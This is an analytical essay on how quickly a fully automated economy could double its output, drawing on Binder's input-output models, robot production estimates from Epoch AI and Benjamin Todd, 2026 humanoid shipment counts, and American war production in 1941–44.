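Binder revised his results in May 2026 after modeling robots and computing more realistically, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The table shows annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets, assuming that the economy reinvests all its output and new capital starts work immediately.

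| Plant hours | Free labour | Central labour cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Even if labour were free, output would take 1.1 years to double at current hours, because existing industry would still have to build the new factories, power lines and machine tools. Plant hours affect the doubling time more than the price of labour does, unless robots and computing are very expensive. "Full production" means that plants use all their equipment during their existing shifts. "Emergency" is the output they could reach in a national emergency, with no limits on hours but with realistic stops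 for maintenance and tool changes. The Census Bureau surveys manufacturers about both. The 168-hour row assumes that every plant runs every hour of the week. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between emergency hours and 168, since robots could service machines faster than people and engineers could design factories to run continuously.

The emergency row has better support than the 168-hour row because it comes from manufacturers' own answers about their plants. No factory runs without ever stopping, and Binder's figures for mining probably exaggerate the gain from running 168 hours a week. The manufacturing survey doesn't cover mines, so he uses employment data that give mining a 46-hour week. That is the average miner's working week, and a mine with several shifts already operates for much longer.

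Running machines harder might also wear them out faster. For the main results, Binder assumes that a machine loses the same share of its value each year however much it runs, which is more realistic for a pipeline than for a cutting tool. If wear rose in line with output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower at emergency hours and 0.09 lower at 168 hours. These changes are small, partly because much of the depreciation in official accounts is obsolescence, which wouldn't occur if technology stood still.

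Binder then doubles the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas, to reflect poorer deposits and some of the cost of replacing fossil fuels, and adds average construction lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The maximum growth rate falls to 0.45 a year at current hours, 0.55 at full production, 0.59 at emergency hours and 0.95 at 168 hours. The last two are his headline figures, and they mean industry would double in 1.2 years at emergency hours or nine months at 168 hours.

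These rates are for an economy very different from today's. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent now. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Although robots would staff this economy, manufacturing them takes only 1.4 percent of output, and data centres take 0.5 percent. Binder warns against reading these shares too literally, since prices would change with the mix.

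The calculation assumes full automation and full reinvestment, so it can't show how likely either is. The person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, likewise commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Other industrial countries

Binder also applied the method to 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with only 45 sectors. He assumed free labour and current hours, and left out the allowances for mining and construction lags. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that have little to do with local factories, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data seem faulty. The growth rates of the other 16 average 0.54 a year, which means a doubling time of 1.3 years, and range from 0.39 in Germany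 to 0.68 in France.

The US figure is 0.54 in this version and 0.61 in the detailed one. Binder attributes the gap to this version's broader sectors, which average fast-growing and slow-growing activities together, and he thinks finer tables would raise the other countries' figures by a similar amount. He may be right, but the two US calculations also use different capital data, which may explain part of the gap.

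The check makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of American accounts. It also shows that doubling times vary more between countries than the headline suggests. Germany is a leading maker of industrial machinery, and its doubling time is 1.8 years even with free labour. If the remaining allowances reduced Germany's growth by the same proportion as America's, its output would double in about 2.4 years at current hours, or about 1.8 years with the US gain from emergency hours. China, which has the world's largest manufacturing industry, isn't in the sample.

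### What the tables cannot show

The tables are in dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities such as tons of steel and hours of machining. Measuring in dollars does not by itself distort the growth rate. If the price of materials doubled in the two-industry example, a dollar of machines would use 80 cents of materials, and materials plants would need 80 cents of machines per dollar of output instead of $1.60. The growth rate would still be 0.525, because only the unit of measurement would have changed.

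The trouble comes from putting different products in one category. Because Binder has capital-output ratios for only about 70 industries, he has to assume that a chip factory needs as much capital per dollar of output as a plant that assembles computers. He also has to match all the cars that companies own to the industry that makes light trucks and utility vehicles. A scarce machine that only a few firms can make would be averaged with other products in the same way, so the calculation would treat the whole category as easy to expand even if that machine was not.

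Data on which industries buy which machines are also thin. According to the Federal Reserve's *FRB Estimates of Manufacturing Investment, Capital Stock, and Capital Services*, detailed figures for each industry's spending on each kind of asset exist only for certain years, and Fed staff estimate the other years from broader totals. Binder also says that he wrote the appendices describing his method with heavy help from AI, and that they are less polished than the main text.

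A more serious problem is that the tables describe average existing plants, while growth requires new ones. The official capital figures are net of depreciation, so a half-worn machine counts at roughly half its original price. Many old machines still produce almost as much as they did when new. For example, a factory that cost $100 million might now be on the books at $50 million and make $50 million worth of goods a year. Its capital-output ratio would be 1 on paper, but a new copy's would be 2. The same problem affects Davidson and Hadshar's ratio for manufacturing.

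An economy that doubled every year or two would regain some of this, because nearly all its machines would be young and few would need replacing. In the two-industry example, if new equipment cost twice its recorded value and none of it wore out, growth would be 0.31 a year instead of 0.525, and the doubling time would be 2.2 years instead of 1.3. The effect in the real economy depends on how quickly ageing machines lose output, which we can't determine from figures for their value. Given this uncertainty and the spread between countries, one to three years is a more defensible range than Binder's nine months to 1.2 years.

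Other errors make the growth estimate too low. The plants in the tables were designed for people, with aisles, lighting and shift patterns that robots might not need. Binder expects industry to grow considerably faster with production methods designed for machine labour. He also leaves out the savings that usually come with larger volumes.

The purchase tables are nearly a decade old, and the surveys behind them predate the boom in AI data centres. Binder partly corrects for this by pricing computing from recent servers. For construction, metals and machinery, which dominate the fastest-growing mix, the age of the data probably matters less, since a steel mill or a crane does much the same job as it did in 2017.

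## How long would the first doubling take, starting from today's economy?

An economy able to double every year would still need several years for its first doubling, because it would start with the wrong mix of industries. Machinery, metals and construction make up about 6 percent of US output today, compared with 43 percent in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Much of the rest of today's output is consumer goods and services. The few existing machine makers would have to use much of their early output to equip more machine makers.

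### Seeding an automated sector

A simple case shows roughly how long the wait would be. Suppose investors put a fixed share of GDP, f, into a new sector staffed entirely by machines. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at the maximum growth rate, g, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. If K is the sector's capital and Y is today's GDP, then:

dK/dt = gK + fY

The first term is the growth that the sector provides for itself, and the second is the money arriving from outside. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is:

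K(t) = (fY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let v be the capital-output ratio. The sector produces as much as today's whole economy once K reaches vY, and total output has then doubled. Solving for the time gives:

T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gv ÷ f)

Binder's maximum growth rate is about 0.6 a year, and v is about 3 for the US economy. Americans invest about 18 percent of GDP, with 13 percentage points going into physical capital, including homes. If all 13 points went to the automated sector, gv ÷ f would be 13.8 and the sector would match today's total output after 4.5 years. It would start slowly, reaching 6 percent of today's output after one year, 17 percent after two and 36 percent after three. The next doubling of total output would take about 1.8 years.

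Cutting the investment 130-fold, to 0.1 percent of GDP (roughly $30 billion a year in the United States), would add only eight years. The sector would then match today's output in 12.5 years, because it would soon fund nearly all its own growth. Halving the investment never adds more than one doubling time.

The growth rate matters more. If automated industry took three years to double, the slow end of the range the data support, the wait would be 8 years with 13 percent of GDP and 28 years with 0.1 percent.

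The choice of v makes these waits slightly too long. A sector that grew by 0.6 a year with everything reinvested would have to make at least 60 cents' worth of goods a year per dollar of capital, so its own capital-output ratio would be at most 1.7. Using 1.7 for v shortens the 4.5-year wait to 3.6 years. A more serious error makes the waits too short. Like the Harrod–Domar model, the formula treats all output as interchangeable.

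### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

To address this, Binder modelled the transition using tables that divide the US economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner looks for the quickest route from today's mix of industries to the mix that grows fastest. At every moment, the planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its capacity allows, and the material balance must always hold, this time including household consumption.

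Binder holds household consumption at today's level. He also fixes net exports and each industry's production methods, except that robots and computers replace the workers. The planner's final goal makes little difference. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in fifteen years would still do best to build up machinery and metals first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip also gains by taking a detour to reach a fast road.

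Industries double at very different times. Binder tracks utilities, which are mostly electricity, because everything else needs energy and utilities grow more slowly than any other industry that matters for growth. Machinery and primary metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity is already a large industry, so the planner can't gain much by redirecting resources to it from elsewhere, and power stations and grids need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Utilities are a strict test because the economy would be making several times as much machinery by the time its electricity output had doubled.

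The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each level if new plant starts work immediately.

| Utilities output | Free labour, current hours | Central labour cost, current hours | Central labour cost, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The price of machine labour again makes little difference, but longer operating hours shorten the first doubling by almost two years. Binder describes the last column as round-the-clock operation, but its growth rate matches the emergency hours in his earlier calculation. At those hours, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix, which doubles about once a year.

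### Construction lags and saving

Construction lags like those in Binder's earlier calculation average 0.3 to 0.5 years across structures and equipment. A half-year lag delays the first doubling of utilities by 1.7 years because the delays accumulate. Machine makers have to wait for their own new plant before they can supply the builders of power stations, who then have a construction lag too.

People would probably also want to consume more as the economy grew. With consumption held at today's level, investment passes 60 percent of GDP by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so he also tried capping the share of GDP that the planner can invest, counting the replacement of worn-out capital as investment. The next table combines those caps with construction lags, assuming emergency hours. Each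 cell gives the years until utilities reach twice and then four times today's output.

| Most of GDP that the planner can invest | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

Investing more than about 70 percent of GDP doesn't help, because the economy can't yet make enough capital goods to use the extra money. Even if people consumed 80 percent of GDP, utilities would double in just under six years, ignoring lags. A military race could raise the share of GDP invested, while attractive new consumer goods could lower it.

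Binder's preferred estimate for the first doubling is four to five years. I am wary of the lower figure because all the results in the second table assume emergency hours. At current hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without lags. If a half-year lag added the same 1.7 years at current hours, the total would be six. The estimate would also be wrong if the maximum growth rate were wrong. If new plants cost so much more than the tables record that the true rate is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the seeding formula gives 6.9 years instead of 4.5. Unlike real investors, the planner also makes no mistakes and knows years ahead what every industry will need.

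On the other hand, the model starts from today's economy, and companies would probably have built up automation and machine making before AI could do every job. That would shorten the first doubling, as would production methods designed for robots. Roughly four to eight years seems reasonable, counting from when AI and robots can do all the work and investors have started to act on it.

Binder expects that in the early years, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

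### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

At emergency hours, Binder's model has about 20 million robots at work in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière (2026) examined whether manufacturers could keep up if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, starts with output in 2025 and its recent growth.

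| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They assume growth slows and output reaches about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, when demand suddenly becomes almost unlimited.

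They made one estimate from past surges in demand, including wartime production and the recent boom in military drones. In the most comparable cases, the surge raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Humanoid output that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold a year, so a surge would raise this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would give:

200,000 × 3.5³ = 8.6 million a year

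200,000 × 5.5³ = 33 million a year

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. Their other estimate is lower because it accounts for how long new factories take to build and which parts would run out.

Most parts are plentiful. Factories already make 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, far more than robots would need. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the compact gearboxes that sit between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary reducers, for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. World output sets a limit for each kind:

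3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

The real limit is lower because other machines need reducers too. Other parts would run short later. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, would limit output to about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors would limit it to about 4.5 million.

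The design doesn't include very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. That would cut today's limit to about 170,000 robots a year. So if Brooks is right that general manual work needs better hands, robots would be harder to mass-produce as well as to design. This lower limit wouldn't apply to robots with simple grippers.

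Reducer makers can expand production fairly quickly. The work requires precision of a few micrometres but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are investing heavily. Existing plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Buildings and workers look less restrictive. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The first new plants would still take most of a year even in China, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 preparing. This leaves about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030, when yearly output might be:

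| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Possible only if things go very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The study leaves out robots that help build more robots, and assumes that ordinary managers and engineers run everything. Both simplifications probably make its later figures too low. They matter less in the first year or two, when few capable robots would be available to help.

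### A billion robots a year from car factories?

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a figure about a hundred times higher. Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, supposes that car makers convert their factories to make robots, and compares the two products by weight:

90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot × 50% lost in conversion = 0.84 billion robots

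He rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks the world might reach that rate in under five years. He offers this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, warns that some part such as a sensor might run short, and asks people who know manufacturing to check it. He notes that without the car factories, an industry that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year would take 17 years to reach a billion.

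Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that combat aircraft production in the Second World War, as he recalled, rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that if governments wanted humanoid robots as badly, output might rise tenfold a year and reach a billion after five years. With superintelligent AI in charge of everything, he thought it would take about one year.

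The wartime pattern that Kokotajlo describes doesn't support going from 10,000 to a billion in five years, which would take five tenfold increases in a row. Two years of tenfold growth followed by annual doubling would reach a billion in 12 years. Todd similarly noted in his answer that wartime industry never quite managed tenfold annual growth for five years. The one-year estimate depends on AI far more capable than people, so it doesn't apply to human-level AI.

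Todd and Epoch AI differ about tenfold on how many robots a car factory could make, which explains part of the gap between their estimates. Todd compares robots and cars by weight and gets nine robots for every car. Denain and Rivière compare floor space instead, and expect a humanoid factory to make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. At that rate, all the world's car plants would produce about 80 million humanoids a year. Floor space seems the better guide, because a robot's many small joints take a lot of assembly and testing however little they weigh. But the robot figure comes largely from the production target of one small factory, Agility Robotics' RoboFab. Denain and Rivière cut that target by 40 percent, to 6,000 robots a year, though the factory currently makes 500 at most.

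The other factor of ten comes from the time allowed and the supply of parts. Todd allows five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three. If output was 10 million a year after three years and then doubled annually, it would be 40 million after five. Todd also has to assume that suppliers keep up with the car plants. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times current production. Car makers could make some of them, since automatic gearboxes contain planetary gears, but the gear teeth in robot joints have to fit together much more tightly. Neither estimate includes help from AI, so that doesn't explain any of the gap. Tens of millions of humanoids a year after five years is therefore much easier to defend than a billion.

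The first doubling needs fewer than a billion robots. If world production of humanoids reached 7 million a year at the end of the third year and doubled during the fourth, there would then be roughly 15 million humanoids, compared with 20 million robots in Binder's model. The totals are close, but his model covers only the United States, and other countries would want robots too. A shortage might slow the transition, though probably not by much at first, because human workers could stay in their jobs and many of the machines would be arms or self-driving excavators instead of humanoids.

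Converting car plants would also do little to speed up the slowest part of the transition. Binder's model let the planner tear down existing capital and reuse its components. Even if all of it could be recovered, utilities would double only a few months sooner. Much of the country's $50 trillion of fixed assets is housing, which doesn't help build factories, and people still need most of what the rest produces.

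### What manufacturers made in 2026

Humanoid robot output grew quickly in 2026, though from a low base. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. That would be about three times the 2025 total, or a doubling every seven months. Makers shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). From that third-quarter pace, output would have to double every ten months to reach the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, so their starting point looks realistic.

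Counts of humanoid robot shipments are unreliable. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts the world total at about 19,100. IDC figures in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) imply about 24,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The groups probably disagree about which machines count as humanoids. A twofold error matters little over five years of rapid growth, since it amounts to one doubling.

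How the robots are used matters more. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing. There are some signs of industrial demand. UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells mainly to car and electronics makers, raised its 2026 shipment forecast for its Walker S humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Tesla is converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub, so the kind of conversion Todd had in mind has begun on a small scale.

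Ordinary market forecasts are far below Epoch AI's ranges. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will grow nearly 95 percent a year, to just over 510,000 in 2030. Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 10 to 20 times higher because they assume robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. If that happened at the end of 2030 instead, manufacturers would start from about 500,000 robots a year rather than 200,000. At the growth rates of past surges, the larger base would save them only six to nine months.

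## What did the United States produce between 1941 and 1944, and how?

Denain and Rivière based part of their robot projections on past surges in demand, including American arms production in the Second World War. In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for enough factories to build 50,000 military aircraft a year, which many people considered unrealistic. In 1944, the country built almost twice that many. Weapons output doubled about once a year between 1941 and 1944, while the whole economy grew far more slowly. Much of the increase in weapons output came from switching workers, metal and factories from civilian goods to weapons.

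### Output by year

Most of the figures below come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw war industry. The aircraft counts come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics, and the tank counts from Alan Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. The 1941 tank figure is an estimate, because Gropman's total of 4,203 also covers the second half of 1940. Gross national product is close to GDP.

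| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Doubling time 1941–43 (years) | Doubling time 1941–44 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All munitions ($ billion, 1943 prices) | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Military aircraft | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Tanks | about 4,000 | 23,884 | 29,497 | 17,565 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Naval and merchant ships ($ billion, 1943 prices) | 1.9 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
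| Synthetic rubber (long tons) | 8,383 | 22,434 | 231,722 | 753,111 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Steel (million tons) | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 20 | 26 |
| Real gross national product ($ billion, 1939 prices) | 111 | 121 | 132 | 135 | 8 | 11 |

Growth looks even faster when measured from 1940, when the country made 6,028 military aircraft and 309 tanks. Over the next four years, yearly aircraft output rose almost 16-fold, an average of one doubling a year, though most of that growth came before 1944. The average plane also became much bigger, as trainers fell from nearly half of the planes accepted in 1941 to 8 percent in 1944. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, puts the increase in total airframe weight between 1940 and 1944 at 45-fold, or a doubling every nine months.

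Merchant shipyards followed a similar path but peaked earlier. They delivered about 19 million tons in 1943, according to the Survey of Current Business' *SCB Centennial Poster 1940s*, and almost 16.5 million in 1944. The War Production Board's total for 1942 through 1944 was nearly 44 million tons, which implies about 8.5 million in 1942, so output more than doubled in 1943.

Growth was fastest in products that the country had barely made before. Steel was already a huge industry, and its output rose by only 8 percent in three years. Gropman puts the whole economy's growth from 1939 to 1944 at 50 percent, a rate that would double it in eight and a half years. That figure depends on how statisticians price new weapons. Alexander Field (2025) explains in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that wartime officials assumed munitions prices were flat, while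 a price index compiled decades later shows them falling, which would make real growth faster.

Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after each surge in demand. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubles in a year.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
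| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small military drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

The fighter figure may be a little high, since Army Air Forces statistics show fighter output growing 2.4-fold a year from 1940 to 1943 and 1.6-fold in 1944. The rubber figure doesn't reflect the industry's slow start. Denain and Rivière note that the industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding. Output was still tiny in 1942, the first full year of war. The two recent surges were much slower than most of the wartime ones, probably because no government redirected its whole economy towards drones or shells.

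### Growth and sacrifice

The War Production Board's accounts show how much of the war effort came from a larger economy and how much from giving up other things. War output here includes military pay and construction as well as weapons.

| Real output, $ billion in 1939 prices | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10 | 53 | 54 |
| Household consumption | 70 | 67 | 68 |
| Other civilian output, including investment | 31 | 12 | 13 |
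| Total | 111 | 132 | 135 |

War output rose by $44 billion between 1941 and 1944. The economy grew by $24 billion, and civilian output fell by $20 billion. Economic growth therefore accounted for about 55 percent of the increase, and the fall in civilian output accounted for the rest.

Total household consumption fell by only about 4 percent and then began to recover, although purchases of durable goods such as cars and refrigerators fell by around 60 percent. Most of the cuts were to other civilian output. Field (2018) reports in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that builders started 533,200 homes in 1941 but only 114,600 in 1944. The country also postponed work on roads and bridges and production of ordinary commercial equipment.

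Wartime production differed from the transition in Binder's model, where the planner puts as much output as possible into new capacity. The wartime government built factories but spent most of its money on weapons, which cannot produce anything. Construction of factories and bases made up 29 percent of combined spending on munitions and war construction in 1942 and less than 5 percent in 1944.

Much of the economy's growth came from people who had not been working. Gropman reports that unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944. Between 1941 and 1944, the labour force grew by about 8 million, and most of the newcomers were women. But the armed forces took nearly 10 million people, so civilian employment rose by only about 5 percent. Employment in manufacturing, mining and construction rose by 20 percent between 1941 and 1943, then fell.

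Factories had been idle too. In 1938, American aircraft companies built fewer than 4,000 civilian and military planes, and most of their plants ran little more than one shift. By the summer of 1940, officials estimated that the existing plants could make 15,000 planes a year. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the Air Forces history, calls that estimate too optimistic, since military planes were usually heavier than civilian ones. Even so, the industry could increase production a great deal before it needed new buildings.

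Longer working weeks and extra shifts both helped raise output. Manufacturing employees worked an average of 40.6 hours a week in 1941. Moving them all to 48 hours would have increased labour input by 18 percent. Adding shifts could raise output per machine by much more. In May 1942, Lockheed, Boeing and North American were running three shifts a day, five days a week, at some of their plants. Machines there could run for up to three times as many hours as those in a single-shift plant, even though they stood idle at weekends.

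### What the car companies converted

The car industry was the largest user of materials the military wanted. According to Field, it consumed 18 percent of the country's steel, 80 percent of its rubber and 34 percent of its lead in 1939. Car companies resisted switching to weapons for much of 1941, wrongly arguing that only a small part of their equipment could make military goods. Some officials also feared that workers would be idle between the last cars and the first military orders.

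The government banned sales of new cars from 1 January 1942 and stopped their production on 22 February. Car companies sent half-finished assemblies and many specialised tools and dies to be melted down. Chrysler made 35 kinds of war equipment, including tanks and 59,000 anti-aircraft guns. Packard took on production of the Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engine after Henry Ford refused to build engines for the British.

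This freed metal for the military, which in 1944 received 55 percent of the country's carbon steel, 75 percent of its alloy steel and 78 percent of its aluminium. Munitions output could therefore grow sevenfold while steel output hardly changed.

Many of the biggest conversion projects were new plants run by car companies, not reused car factories. Chrysler's Dodge division built an aircraft engine plant in Chicago with 6.4 million square feet of floor space, as much as the entire American aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. The car companies supplied managers and engineers who understood mass production, which aircraft makers had never needed. The five leading airframe companies had an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to build up management was one of the main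 limits on how fast the industry could expand.

### New plants and the stock of capital

Private companies were reluctant to pay for factories that might be useless after the war. In the summer of 1940, aircraft makers held out against a tighter limit on profits and asked to write off new plants against tax over five years instead of 16 to 20. Seven weeks after Congress provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Congress gave way on both points in October. The government eventually paid for 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, usually by building a factory and leasing it to a company. It also paid for 97 percent of construction in the synthetic rubber industry.

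Field has estimated how much this added to the country's manufacturing capital. Government-owned plant was equal to about 8 percent of private manufacturing capital in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944. The growth of the total also depends on what happened to the private stock. If that stayed level, total capital grew by 39 percent in three years:

1.50 ÷ 1.08 = 1.39

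Field's 2018 paper gives no yearly wartime figures for the private stock but finds that it grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. If it had grown at that rate during the war, the increase in total capital would have been 56 percent:

1.39 × 1.12 = 1.56

The lower figure is probably more accurate, since shortages and controls held back private investment during the war and companies could catch up afterwards. By either figure, manufacturing capital was on course to double in about five to six years, while munitions output was doubling every year.

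Capital grew at about the same pace as total industrial output. Gropman cites a 45 percent rise in industrial production between 1941 and 1944. The figure is rough because, as Field points out, more than half of the official index was based on hours worked and assumed productivity gains by 1944. The mix of products changed dramatically. Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment except cars rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 percent by 1948.

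A favoured industry could still expand its own plant very quickly. The aircraft industry's floor space grew from about 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to more than 167 million in 1943, doubling about once a year. It could grow this fast because it started small and could draw builders, steel and machine tools from a much larger economy.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, became the most famous of the new factories. In late 1940, the Air Corps chose Ford to help produce the B-24, a four-engine bomber that Consolidated had designed. Ford was to make 100 sets of parts a month for Consolidated and Douglas to assemble in Texas and Oklahoma. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941, around the time the government expanded the plan to 150 sets of parts and 200 finished bombers a month.

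The next table shows how many finished B-24s the Army accepted from Willow Run and three other plants.

| Plant | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego (existing plant, enlarged) | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |
| Ford, Willow Run (new) | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth (new) | 0 | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 |
| Douglas, Tulsa (new) | 0 | 8 | 394 | 562 |

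By the end of 1942, about 20 months after construction began, Willow Run had delivered 24 bombers. It averaged 108 a month in 1943 and 333 a month in 1944, so it took about three years to reach full output. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, no other single plant has produced as much airframe weight in a year.

Ford caused some of the delay. The company set up a complete assembly line from the start, had trouble adapting car-making methods to airframes and needed more help from aircraft companies than it expected. But the new plants in Fort Worth and Tulsa, which aircraft companies ran, delivered even fewer bombers in 1942. Consolidated's enlarged San Diego plant delivered far more than all three that year because it already had a workforce making the plane.

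Mass production also made design changes difficult. Ford eventually refused further change orders from the military, so crews flew thousands of new aircraft to modification centres, where workers replaced some of the equipment. The acceptance figures therefore somewhat overstate the flow of finished planes.

According to acceptance figures, Willow Run produced a bomber every 2.2 hours on average in 1944, not counting the sets of parts that other plants assembled. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *gearing up victory* gives a higher rate of one every hour, day and night, by 1944.

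### A late start and an early peak

Field calculates that barely 5 percent of US real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By then, companies had delivered only one in twelve of the aircraft they would eventually make, and none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane.

The Air Forces history nevertheless attributes much of the later success to what the government and industry did in 1940 and 1941. It suggests British and French orders, which paid for early expansion, may have brought peak production forward by as much as a year. This is compatible with Field's figures, because new factories took so long to start producing. The early orders cost little compared with later ones, but they gave companies time to enlarge plants, design tools and train managers.

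Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, came first. American companies made about 7,000 a year during the Depression, 110,000 in 1940 and 185,000 in 1941. Output reached an annual rate of 365,000 in August 1942 and fell to less than half that by 1944. War construction also peaked in 1942. The mobilisation as a whole peaked in November 1943, according to Field. Binder's planner follows much the same order, building up machinery first and switching to final goods later.

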